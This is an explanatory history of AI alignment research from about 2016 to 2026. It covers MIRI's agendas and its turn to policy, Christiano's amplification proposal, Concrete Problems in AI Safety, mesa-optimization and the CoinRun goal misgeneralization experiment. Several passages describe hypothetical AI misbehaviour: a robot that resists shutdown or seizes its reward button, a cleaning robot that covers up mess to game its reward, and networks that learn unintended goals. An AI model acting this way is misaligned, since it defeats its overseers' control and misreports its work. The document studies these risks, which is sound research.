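Yudkowsky's example, AlphaGo Zero, counts against his own 2002 claim that a mind needs many specialized parts at least as much as it counts against Hanson, unless Go is, as Hanson replied, too narrow a task to be much evidence about minds. Yudkowsky conceded that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains".

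### What the early researchers had expected

Critics have since accused Yudkowsky of betting on symbolic AI and then applying the same warnings to deep learning without explaining the change. Clara Collier made this complaint more carefully in her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. She said his 2008 posts described hand-coded systems and that he had long doubted neural networks, a doubt he later admitted was a mistake. She was troubled that his conclusions had stayed the same when the technology was so different.

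Another critic remembered a Facebook exchange from around 2016 in which Yudkowsky supposedly favored symbolic AI over deep learning, and some people cited this recollection as evidence. In January 2026 the critic looked up the comments, found that important details of the recollection were wrong, and added corrections asking readers to treat it as unreliable.

Texts from the time don't support the claim that Yudkowsky bet on traditional symbolic AI. He had rejected its hand-written tokens in 2002, and in a 2008 post, "Logical or Connectionist AI?", he wrote that symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". In the same post he mocked people who still presented neural networks as a revolutionary idea after thirty years, but he praised a robotics project that used neural networks, whose builders had copied a biological mechanism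 they understood in detail. MIRI's Muehlhauser expected in 2013 that the easiest route to AGI would probably involve a lot of machine learning.

Yudkowsky had thought people would need to understand a good deal about how intelligence works before they could build it, whether with rules, networks or something else. He also underestimated how far neural networks would get. In 2023 he told the interviewer Lex Fridman that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had just released, had gone further than he thought its type of network would, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

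A MIRI employee has replied to the critics that Yudkowsky's main argument never depended on the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning. According to the employee, Yudkowsky always thought a sufficiently powerful AI would be very hard to align, even if its builders thoroughly understood its parts, and opaque parts only made the problem worse. This is a fair defense of the warning, since a mistake about which method will work first doesn't show that the result will be safe. But it doesn't defend the plan, because writing goals into a design and reading them back requires a design, and Yudkowsky had expected more time to develop one.

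### MIRI's second agenda

MIRI responded to the new results by adding a research program, led by Jessica Taylor, on aligning systems like those machine learning was already producing. When MIRI (2016) answered questions about it online that October, someone asked why an organization that tried to do neglected research was moving into a crowded field. Taylor replied that the particular problems she had chosen were still neglected, and that AI systems people could already build were easier to think about. She also argued that if AGI came soon, less safety research would exist by then, so work aimed at that case was especially valuable.

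MIRI's talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* sets out three assumptions behind the program, which it presents as plausible but not certain: future systems will probably still rely heavily on something like deep learning, AGI may arrive within a couple of decades, and people should build AGI to perform particular tasks, such as curing cancer. The third assumption is a large retreat from coherent extrapolated volition, the far broader goal Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. MIRI hoped that an AI with a limited task could help remove the immediate danger, giving people more time to build anything more ambitious.

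A robot that makes sandwiches illustrates several of the agenda's six problems. The robot might seize the button that rewards it, or stop people from switching it off, even if that only raised its chance of making a sandwich from 99.9% to 99.9999%. Both problems were familiar from agent foundations. The robot might also make something that counts as a sandwich but is poisonous or too small to see. The other problems were that people may be unable to judge a clever system's work, that imitating people is harder than it sounds, and that examples may not show a system which rule its trainers had in mind.

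The last of these is the problem in the story about the Army's tanks. MIRI considered an existing method called "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which a system keeps every rule that fits its examples and asks for help when those rules disagree. Suppose two rules fit all the Army's training photographs, "there is a tank" and "the sky is cloudy". When the Pentagon shows the system a tank on a sunny day, the rules disagree, so the system asks for the right answer and uses it to eliminate the weather rule.

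In this simple setting, every question eliminates at least one rule. A system that starts with 1,000 rules, one of them correct, therefore asks at most 999 questions and never gives a wrong answer. Real labels can be noisy, so the general method works with probabilities and asks when its models' predictions differ by more than a set amount.

The guarantee depends on the correct rule being on the list. If the Army's list contains only "the sky is cloudy" and "the picture is dark", both rules may reject a picture of a tank in bright sunshine, and the system will be confidently wrong. MIRI acknowledged that the real world won't be among the possibilities a system considers, and that the method works only for very simple kinds of model. It was studying a weaker requirement, that the system never give a possibility less than a fixed fraction of the probability it should have. If the fraction is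 one hundredth, a rule that should have 20% must get at least 0.2%. Early results were encouraging in some cases but fell far short of a guarantee about a network with millions of weights.

### Accidents with a cleaning robot

Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Christiano, Chris Olah and two others. The paper examined what could go wrong with the kinds of system that researchers were already training, and focused on problems they could immediately study in experiments.

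*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was about accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes its definition, under which an accident happens when a designer has an objective in mind but the system produces "harmful and unexpected results". This covers both a household robot that breaks a vase and an AGI that turns against its makers, and engineers could work on the first without believing in the second.

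*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists the five problems, which the original paper illustrated with a cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: its owner can't check every item it throws away, so it has to learn from limited feedback.
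- Safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional change: what it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

Earlier safety engineering offered only partial help. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that such engineering assumes people have explicitly programmed how a system controls its actions, whereas a trained robot acts on weights that nobody wrote. *Concrete Problems* took this as its starting point. Researchers could measure how many vases its example robot broke without being able to read the robot's goal.

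That made progress possible without a theory of intelligence, but it also limited what the measurements could show. A robot that breaks no vases in a thousand tests may have learned to avoid damage in general or only to avoid breaking vases. MIRI described the two programs as complementary, with *Concrete Problems* more empirical and agent foundations neutral about how anyone would build an AGI.

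### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In November 2016 Christiano gave an argument for making trained systems the main subject of alignment research. He used "prosaic AGI" for an AGI that people build with roughly existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align such a system. His argument went roughly as follows:

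1. Prosaic AGI is possible, and may come soon.
2. Nobody knows how to align it.
3. Building it won't necessarily teach anyone how to align it.
4. Researchers already have methods similar to the ones its makers would use, so they can start work now.
5. Aligning prosaic AGI should therefore be a priority.

The first premise needs only a reasonable chance of being true. Christiano thought a large network might reproduce the quick judgments people make without reflection, and that memory, attention and reinforcement learning might supply the rest. AlphaGo already had this general form, using a network for quick judgment and search for deliberation.

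Christiano's third premise departed most from the old plan, in which the theory needed to build an AGI would also have helped to align it. If builders can succeed by enlarging networks, they may finish with a working AGI and no more insight than they had at the start. Yudkowsky, who described a similar "nightmare scenario" in 2008, had concluded that people should find other methods, but Christiano wanted to find out whether people could align systems built by enlarging networks. He thought even proof that they couldn't would be useful, because it would give people a better reason to coordinate and avoid building such systems.

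Christiano's own proposal built up oversight in stages. Suppose a person has to judge a plan of 1,000 pages, which is more than she can check. She gives ten pages to each of 100 copies of an AI assistant she trusts and reads their short reports. With their help, she can judge the plan better than she could alone. Christiano called this step amplification. Engineers then train a new assistant to give the same verdicts by itself, and she uses copies of it to judge harder plans. Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo Zero had improved in the same way, by training a network to match what the network and the search achieved together.

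Mistakes are easier to detect in Go, because the rules determine who won and any mistake in the search will eventually lose games. There is no comparable test for whether the 100 assistants missed a flaw that appears only when someone reads page 3 together with page 900. If the new assistant learns to make the same mistake, later ones may make it too.

Christiano had already defended these ideas in the 2016 LessWrong discussion. He thought an AI didn't have to solve deep questions about values, as long as it wanted to defer to people on them. His opponent doubted that an AI with poor judgment in philosophy would notice when it needed to ask, and gave the example of an AI whose trading partner proposes to merge their two systems. The proposal includes arguments that the owner's AI can't evaluate. The owner shouldn't read them either, because a much smarter AI wrote them to persuade him, but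 he loses bargaining power with every second he hesitates. Christiano liked the example and wanted to think about it further, but he didn't expect the loss to be large. He regarded improving philosophy as a separate problem from keeping an AI under human control.

### MIRI's answer

In the October 2016 session with MIRI, Soares said he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be to align an AI without "a correct theoretically principled understanding" of how it does its abstract reasoning. Both men saw this disagreement as one of the central reasons they worked on different projects. According to a colleague's later summary, Soares expected an aligned AGI to combine ordinary machine learning with components that didn't resemble it.

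Yudkowsky gave the strongest statement of MIRI's view in a 2018 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris. "Our current methods of alignment do not scale," he said. He granted that a system trained to play Go will play Go. But AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, had no general model of the world, did not reflect on itself, never had to act in new kinds of situation, and wasn't smarter than the people training it. He argued that its good behavior was therefore no evidence of how a system that differed in all these ways would behave.

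He then argued that training a system very hard to do X until it becomes generally intelligent doesn't give it the explicit goal of doing X, just as natural selection produced people who don't aim to spread their genes. Choosing a harmless task wouldn't avoid this difficulty. He thought getting an AI to put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe was already 90% of the work, if not 99%.

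Christiano replied that during training, engineers could deliberately create situations in which the intended goal and other likely goals call for different actions, and use whatever they could learn about the system's thinking to choose those situations. He also rejected the assumption that the overseers of a vastly more intelligent AI would be no better equipped than people are today. He argued that engineers would have slightly less capable systems before they had a superintelligence, and could use those to supervise the next one.

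This answers the claim that overseers must be hopelessly outmatched, provided capability rises in small enough steps and each supervising system is itself trustworthy. Yudkowsky doubted the first condition, and AlphaGo's rapid rise had made him doubt it more. The second requires someone to establish, at least once, what a trained network is trying to do before anyone can rely on it to check its successor.

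## MIRI's search for a transparent substitute and its turn to policy, 2017 to 2026

While Christiano looked for ways to align trained networks, MIRI began trying in 2017 to replace the method used to train them. It kept most of this work secret. By the end of 2020 its leaders had largely given up on it, and by 2024 their first priority was to get governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.

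### New foundations for optimization

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described the program with several colleagues in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner about three years earlier. Their most ambitious goal was a new basis for optimization, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". Optimization means searching for whatever scores best on some measure, as gradient descent searches for weights that give a low error.

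MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that people could follow as thinking, without returning to the hand-written tokens of symbolic AI. It planned to build software for experimenting with alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet reproduced on a computer.

Soares withheld the technical details, but he said the group wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language in which every piece of data has a type. The computer checks that the types fit together before it runs the program. If a programmer gives miles and kilometers different types, the check rejects any line that adds one to the other. More powerful type systems let a programmer define a type such as "a list in increasing order". A sorting program then passes the check only if the programmer supplies a proof that its output is in order. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who joined MIRI in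 2018, looked for obstacles in neighboring research that he could remove for his colleagues. He wanted programming languages that were fast and allowed strong guarantees about programs.

The new method had to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, but it didn't have to match machine learning in efficiency, speed of development or ease of use. Soares didn't expect it to sort pictures of cats any time soon. He didn't want to spend time making existing systems more reliable, because he thought an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

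In the meantime MIRI judged its progress by what Soares called deconfusion, or learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. His example was infinity. If 8 plus infinity is infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to prove that 8 is 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not have resolved this, but a student today can, because later mathematicians developed better concepts.

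MIRI wanted to know whether anyone can put a reliable upper limit on how much optimization happens inside a system. For example, a delivery company might allow its route planner to compare only 1,000 routes. But if the planner calls another program that compares a million, counting only the planner's own comparisons would miss most of the optimization.

### What a replacement would have to do

MIRI published no design. The taxi model from the beginning of this history shows why the task is hard. Gradient descent can train a model to fit fares, recognize photographs or play Go because it works whether or not the numbers it adjusts mean anything.

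Suppose the taxi company, which charges $3 a mile, records the length of every ride in both miles and kilometers. A programmer writes "fare = a × miles + b × kilometers" and starts with both weights at 0. Taking a mile as 1.6 kilometers, the model predicts every fare correctly if a + 1.6b = 3, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. At each step, gradient descent changes b by 1.6 times as much as a, because the number of kilometers is always 1.6 times the number of miles. So b ends up as 1.6a, and:

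a + 1.6 × 1.6a = 3, which gives a ≈ 0.84 and b ≈ 1.35

The model now gets every fare right, but anyone who read the weights would think the company had two separate charges. A transparent method would have to choose, from all the settings that work, one that people can understand. That isn't straightforward even for fares, because "$3 a mile" and "$1.875 a kilometer" are equally simple and the company decided on only the first. For recognizing cats or playing Go, nobody can say in advance what the right rule looks like.

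Charlie Steiner raised the same difficulty in a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post that linked to the announcement. He pointed out that a neural network is a very flexible model for gradient descent to adjust. A model that recognizes cats will be complicated, and he doubted that using another kind of model would change that. At best, he thought, someone might build the model from small reusable units, each about the size of a human thought and with few connections between them. This was an outsider's guess, and MIRI disclosed nothing that would confirm it.

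Some existing programs do search in a way people can check. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a set of logical statements true together. Suppose a host has three rules for a dinner:

- Ann or Bob must come.
- If Ann comes, Carl must come.
- If Ann comes, Carl must stay away.

The solver tries inviting Ann and finds that Carl would have to be both present and absent. It adds the rule "Ann doesn't come" and concludes that Bob must come. The solver has learned this rule from its failed attempt, and anyone can trace why it follows from the old ones. But a person must first write the problem in logic, and nobody knows how to do that for "this is a picture of a cat".

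In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), Kwa recalls that his team, working on a later and separate MIRI project, wrote a solver of this kind from scratch while studying symbolic reasoning. He had the impression that most attempts at symbolic AI had failed, but he didn't know why, and he thought the team could have looked more widely at the field's modern descendants.

Even if MIRI had found a working method, AGI developers might not have adopted it. MIRI hoped to pass on its understanding to whoever built AGI, probably companies competing with one another. A company would have had to accept a slower and less capable method for the sake of safety, unless MIRI's ideas also helped with ordinary machine learning. Soares took seriously the possibility that they would, and it was one of his reasons for secrecy.

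### Research behind closed doors

From 2018, MIRI kept its research private by default. Its researchers shared a result with outsiders only after deciding that sharing it would probably do some particular good.

Soares used two comparisons to explain the worry that publishing alignment results could speed up AI. Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with upper and lower limits. If a room is between 2.9 and 3.1 meters wide and between 3.9 and 4.1 meters long, multiplying the lower limits and then the upper limits shows that its area is between 11.31 and 12.71 square meters. The method guarantees a limit on the error but makes no calculation faster, so an alignment result like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognize a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, so a result like it could speed up AI. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which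 of the two its own results would resemble.

He noted that this risk was smaller if AGI was very close, because a new theory wouldn't have time to influence how companies built it. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

Soares also gave reasons that didn't depend on danger. Researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Writing papers also took time, and Soares thought half-finished ideas were of little use to others. He compared them to Michael Faraday's long notebooks on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations.

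He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, get advice from outside scientists and show donors that its work was worth funding. Readers of Bensinger's post added others. A doctoral student working on AIs with limited impact feared that he would spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another reader pointed out that future researchers learn a field from what is already public, so MIRI was cutting itself off from the people it would want to hire in five years. A reader who worked on preventing biological attacks supported the policy's reasoning, because his field also avoids publishing ideas that could help an attacker, but he confirmed that keeping private thoughts apart from public ones is a real burden.

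Buck Shlegeris divided his time at MIRI between the secret research and recruiting. In November 2019 he said he worried very little about missing criticism from people who would never have studied the work closely, and more about losing contributions from outsiders who would have. He also admitted that he wasn't sure MIRI's research directions were good, and sometimes wondered whether he should stop and evaluate them instead of just helping as much as he could. By 2021 he had left to help run Redwood Research, a new organization that does alignment experiments with machine learning.

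MIRI also kept projects secret from its own staff, according to Jessica Taylor, who had led its machine learning agenda and left in 2017. She wrote in 2021 that she had learned almost nothing about her colleagues' secret projects, and that researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on.

Kwa's later experience suggests that secrecy may have deprived MIRI of useful criticism. When his team eventually talked to Shlegeris, Shlegeris pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to what other computer scientists had already tried for easy discoveries to remain. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa suggests that a team would do better to work in public until its results started to look impressive and only then go private, since a breakthrough was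 unlikely to arrive all at once.

### A solution nobody could check

MIRI also kept secret a result on one of its oldest problems. Soares said in the 2018 update that he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original version of the tiling problem while working on the new directions. In that version, Löb's theorem stops an AI from approving a successor that reasons the same way it does.

Soares promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and explained that he no longer spent much time writing papers. MIRI still listed it as forthcoming in its review of 2018. That review also included a public result by Sam Eisenstat, which solved a version of the problem for agents that use logical induction.

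Löb's theorem is proven, so Soares's solution must have changed another part of the problem, such as what the AI has to prove before it builds a successor. That change might be harmless, or it might remove the guarantee that made the problem worth solving. A logician could probably have determined which from a written proof, but the announcement gave no argument.

### Three years of growth

The program needed engineers as well as unusual mathematicians, so MIRI could expand much faster than before. At the end of 2017 it set out to hire about ten researchers in two years. MIRI (2019) reported that it had hired eight and that a ninth would start in February 2020, bringing the research team to 20. Engineers were harder to find than MIRI had hoped. Shlegeris, who did most of their technical interviews, had expected to hire about ten in a year but hired about five.

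According to MIRI (2024), its spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $3.75 million in 2018 and $6 million in 2019, then peaked at $7.7 million in 2020. These figures include workshops, offices and agent foundations research as well as the new program.

MIRI became less confident in its progress reports as the team grew. It called the new program's progress in 2018 "steady and significant", though slower than it would have liked. It had also predicted how much it would achieve in each of five areas of its public research, which was mostly agent foundations. The results matched the prediction in two areas and fell short in three, partly because MIRI kept more of the work private than it had expected.

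At the end of 2019, Soares said that progress had again been slower than he expected. He felt a little less confused each week. For example, he had realized that order theory, the mathematics of rankings, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed to have spent so much time clearing up his own thinking, but he expected more exciting results "reasonably soon".

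Only the researchers could tell whether they were less confused. A machine learning team can find out within days that its new method is worse at recognizing cats than the old one, whereas MIRI had deliberately chosen work that would produce no such results for years. Soares pointed out that years can pass between sizeable results in such research, but the same would be true of a program that was making no progress.

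### "Largely failed"

MIRI (2020) announced in December 2020 that it was changing its strategy. Soares wrote that the attempt to find a basis for alignable AI without gradient descent had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it for it to remain their main work.

He was unsure why. The team might have carried out the research badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the theory behind the program might have been wrong. If MIRI had made mistakes, a better team could succeed. If the problem was too hard, even a good team would need many more years, and if the theory was wrong, neither skill nor time would help. MIRI published nothing that would let outsiders tell which explanation was right.

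MIRI said it had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how difficult alignment was and how soon AGI might arrive. A line of research that needs thirty years makes sense if AGI is fifty years away but not if it is ten years away, even if the research is going equally well.

It is less clear how far away MIRI's leaders thought AGI was in 2020. In 2021 Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. In a late 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median estimate was nine years, and one answer of 52 years raised the average to 14.6. Both figures came after the decision to stop the program, and the poll also came after GPT-4's release, so they can't show what the program's leaders believed at the time.

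The COVID-19 pandemic doesn't seem to explain the outcome. It closed MIRI's Berkeley office in 2020, but MIRI thought that its new arrangements, in which some researchers lived and worked together in the countryside, had helped it run more decisive experiments and change direction sooner. MIRI wasn't short of money either, since Open Philanthropy alone had given it $4.38 million that year.

Some of the researchers left, some turned to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the program. Soares still had some hope for the theory behind it. A small team had worked on the program for a few years, so its failure is weak evidence that a transparent replacement for gradient descent is impossible. It is stronger evidence that such a replacement would not be ready soon, which was what mattered for the old plan.

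### Agent foundations after 2020

MIRI's mathematical research on ideal agents continued alongside the secret program and after it ended. MIRI singled out two new theories from 2020.

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the assumption that an agent has a fixed boundary. Someone studying a road accident might treat the driver as the agent and the car as part of the environment, or treat the driver and car together as one agent. Garrabrant represents each choice as a table. The rows are the agent's possible actions, the columns are what the environment can do, and the entries are the outcomes. He works out how different tables for the same situation are related, including when one agent is part of another.

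Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with an agent whose hypotheses may not include the truth. The learning method MIRI had studied in 2016 failed in that situation. Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis leave some facts unspecified. Suppose an agent knows only that a box of 100 balls contains between 30 and 60 red ones, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 if the next ball drawn is red. An ordinary reasoner has to settle on one probability, perhaps 45%, and pays up to 45 cents. An infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst case its knowledge allows, which is 30 red balls, so it pays at most 30 cents. Its hypothesis is correct for any number of red balls from 30 to 60.

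MIRI supported agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. In June 2024 Garrabrant and his team left to continue the work as independent researchers. MIRI's leaders no longer expected agent foundations to produce results in time.

### Yudkowsky in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions from a group of invited researchers, most of them anonymous, in an online chat. The first question was what he would have everyone work on if he were in charge. He replied that he didn't know, that the situation looked "incredibly grim", and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could only prepare to take advantage of some unexpected good news.

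He had been unpleasantly surprised by how little design AI systems needed to handle many kinds of tasks, and by how quickly they improved with more computing power. In 2002 he had thought a mind would need many carefully fitted parts. If it didn't, companies could reach AGI without learning most of what he had expected them to need to know.

Steve Omohundro, a more optimistic computer scientist, argued in the chat for a version of the old plan. He wanted AI developers to prove mathematically that their systems would stay within safe limits, and eventually wanted hardware that would run only software that came with such a proof. Omohundro thought deep learning was a sloppy and temporary method. Engineers could already use interval arithmetic to prove limits on the rounding errors in a network's calculations, which typically only doubled the computation required.

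Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't afraid of rounding errors, and asked what the theorem would be. Omohundro gave the example of a robot butler that must not leave the house. Engineers can describe the robot's position and the walls exactly, so they can state precisely what they want to prove. "The robot is not trying to harm anyone" is much harder to state, because it depends on what the numbers inside the robot represent.

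Yudkowsky went further, saying that a more readable kind of AI might not solve this. Even if a machine learned its own concepts in a tidy logical form, those concepts would lack explanatory comments and would not quite match human concepts or the world. A proof about them would therefore guarantee nothing about people's safety. His 2002 design had the same gap. By 2021 he expected that people would face a dangerous AGI without knowing how to tell what it was thinking.

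He was no more hopeful about politics. When someone suggested making the public afraid of AGI research, he doubted it would delay the research long enough to help. He also worried that officials would use that fear to argue that their own country must build AGI first.

### From research to a halt

Two years later MIRI decided to take its case to the public after all. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023, gave two main reasons. First, MIRI had even less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Second, people outside the field had responded better than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Later that year, at a forum Bourgon attended,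 the majority leader of the US Senate began by asking everyone for their probability that AI would lead to doomsday.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* named public communication and policy change as the new top priority, ahead of technical research. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If they wouldn't agree yet, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

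A halt would leave the alignment problem unsolved. Yudkowsky and Soares now believed that people at their present level of ability shouldn't try to solve it. They wanted to make people more intelligent first, for example through whole brain emulation, and leave alignment to those more intelligent people. In 2008 Yudkowsky had expected AI to arrive before emulation. He now hoped governments would hold AI back long enough for emulation to come first.

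MIRI published its new strategy with a dissent by one of its staff. The dissenter argued that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning and should use that skill to help regulators, for instance by working out how to measure whether an AI is safe. The dissenter also said that technical evidence might persuade AI companies and government scientists when philosophical arguments would not. A critic outside MIRI predicted that the campaign would have little political influence but would discourage people from working on alignment.

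The change made MIRI's message much simpler. MIRI had needed Löb's theorem to explain why a problem in its 2014 agenda was interesting. Now it could argue that superintelligence will probably cause a catastrophe if people build it before they are ready, and that they are nowhere near ready. MIRI still supported some alignment research, but it was hiring writers and governance researchers. At the end of 2024 it had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and didn't know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund its policy work.

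Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The book argues that companies grow modern AI rather than craft it, that a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone, and that governments must therefore agree to stop its development worldwide. In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft of such an agreement, which would limit the size of training runs and track the chips used for them. By October 2026 governments had not agreed to such a halt.

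## Why trained networks were judged bad news, and the replies, 2018 to 2026

MIRI's call for a halt rests on the judgment that people don't yet know how to make a powerful trained network safe. Yudkowsky defended this judgment in June 2022 in "AGI Ruin", a list of about 40 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He wrote that he would settle for a powerful AGI with less than an even chance of killing a billion people, rather than demand proof that it was safe. He thought people could probably build a safe superintelligence within six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Without it, he thought they would have to get everything important right on the first attempt capable of killing them.

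The part of his case that concerns trained networks has four steps:

1. AGI will come from general learning methods and large amounts of computing power.
2. These methods produce ability without an explanation of it.
3. Makers can reward behavior but can't write in a goal, and many different goals lead to the same behavior during training.
4. Neither inspecting a network nor testing it reliably shows which goal it learned.

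If all of this is true, the makers of an AGI won't know what it is trying to do until it acts in situations they never tested.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) made the best-known argument that learning and computing power would outperform hand-coded human knowledge. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation had beaten the alternatives "by a large margin". Researchers usually work as if their computing power will stay fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and much more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten. A program that learns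 can use all of the extra computing power, while one full of experts' rules may hardly benefit from it.

Sutton drew a second lesson that contradicts the old plan more directly. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and to build in only the methods that can discover such things. Yudkowsky's 2002 design instead had largely hand-written senses. If Sutton is right about minds, a designed AGI might also have become very hard to interpret once it had learned enough about the world.

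GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, fitted Sutton's argument. It was a network with 175 billion weights, trained to predict the next piece of a text. Given a few examples in its input, it could translate, answer questions or do simple sums without further training. In the *Full Transcript* of a 2023 interview with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky calls GPT-3 "a big leap forward" and finds it unclear whether ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on the same technology, is more or less general than a chimpanzee.

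One objection is that such systems may never become reliable enough. Yudkowsky said in the same interview that language models were good for jobs where being right 80% of the time is enough, but not for those that need 99.999%. The difference grows with the length of a job. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 20-step job only about once in 87 attempts, whereas one that is right 99.999% of the time will fail about once in 5,000. He hoped companies wouldn't find a way to fix this, but he didn't expect to be so lucky. OpenAI's president has suggested that GPT-6 Astra could qualify as AGI. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models stopped improving in 2023.

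### Opaque brains and adjustable weights

Few people deny that training produces abilities without an explanation of how they work, but critics dispute how much this matters. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, argued in 2023 that engineers have far more control over a network than anyone has over a brain. They can copy the network, run it again on the same input, and use gradient descent to adjust every weight towards the behavior they want. Parents can do none of this to a child's neurons, yet most children grow up with values their parents recognize.

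This is a good answer to the claim that opacity alone makes a system uncontrollable, because engineers can correct a network without understanding it, as long as they notice the mistake. But they can have access to the weights without knowing what the weights mean. The owner of the taxi company could see and change both weights in the model that used miles and kilometers, and would still have thought that it charged customers twice. Parents also have a large advantage, because a child's brain resembles their own. Yudkowsky expected a language model's thoughts to be very unlike a person's, even if someone found a way to read them. Researchers have since made some progress in reading networks, but not enough to determine what a large model is trying to do.

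### How a network could acquire the wrong goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates what a system is for from what it pursues. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without trying to. A person searched for a shape that would do the job, but the cap itself does no searching. Most networks are like the cap. Gradient descent searches for weights that recognize cats, and the finished network just applies them. But gradient descent might also produce what Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimizer, a network that compares possible plans and picks the one that scores best by some standard of its own. Nobody writes this standard, and training merely favors whatever standard leads to good results on the training tasks.

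They gave a simple model of when this might happen. Suppose a training process can apply a total amount of optimization, P. It can use some of it to prepare responses in advance, divided among N kinds of situation that each need a different response. It can use the rest to give the network a search of strength x, which the network can apply in full to whatever situation it meets. If that search costs f(x), the optimization available in each situation is:

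(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and a search of strength x uses up x² of it. With 2 kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 1, and prepared responses provide almost all of a total of about 5,000. With 100 kinds, the best choice is x = 50, and the search provides 50 of a total of 125. With 200, the best choice is to put everything into the search. So the more varied the tasks, the more a network gains by searching for what to do instead of relying on prepared responses. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They also thought that the networks of 2019 didn't contain dangerous searches of this kind.

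If a network does pursue a goal, Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching that goal to what its trainers reward inner alignment. They call the separate problem of rewarding the right thing outer alignment. They imagine an agent trained to find the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish them. In a building with blue doors and red chairs, the first goes to a door and the second goes to a chair. The second agent is inner misaligned. It may navigate as skillfully as the first, which makes it more dangerous than an agent that gets lost.

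Some people go further and argue that a trained network will probably have the wrong goal, because far more wrong goals than right ones fit the training data. In 2024 Belrose and Pope objected that the same kind of counting wrongly predicts that networks will fail on new cases. For example, ten yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 1,024 ways. If a network is trained on the correct yes-or-no answers for 900 of them, about 2 × 10³⁷ rules fit the training data, one for each way of answering the other 124. Only one of those rules gets all 124 right, so by counting alone, the network should do no better than chance on them. Real networks often do much better, because training favors some rules, especially simple ones.

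Belrose and Pope are right that we can learn little from the number of possible goals alone. We also need to know which goals training favors. The simplest goal that fits the data is sometimes the one the trainers had in mind, but sometimes an unintended goal is easier to learn, such as "red" instead of "door".

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers have tested this in CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. The player starts at the far left and must collect a single coin at the far right while avoiding the obstacles and monsters in between. Only the coin earns a reward.

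In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward during training, so gradient descent had no error to correct.

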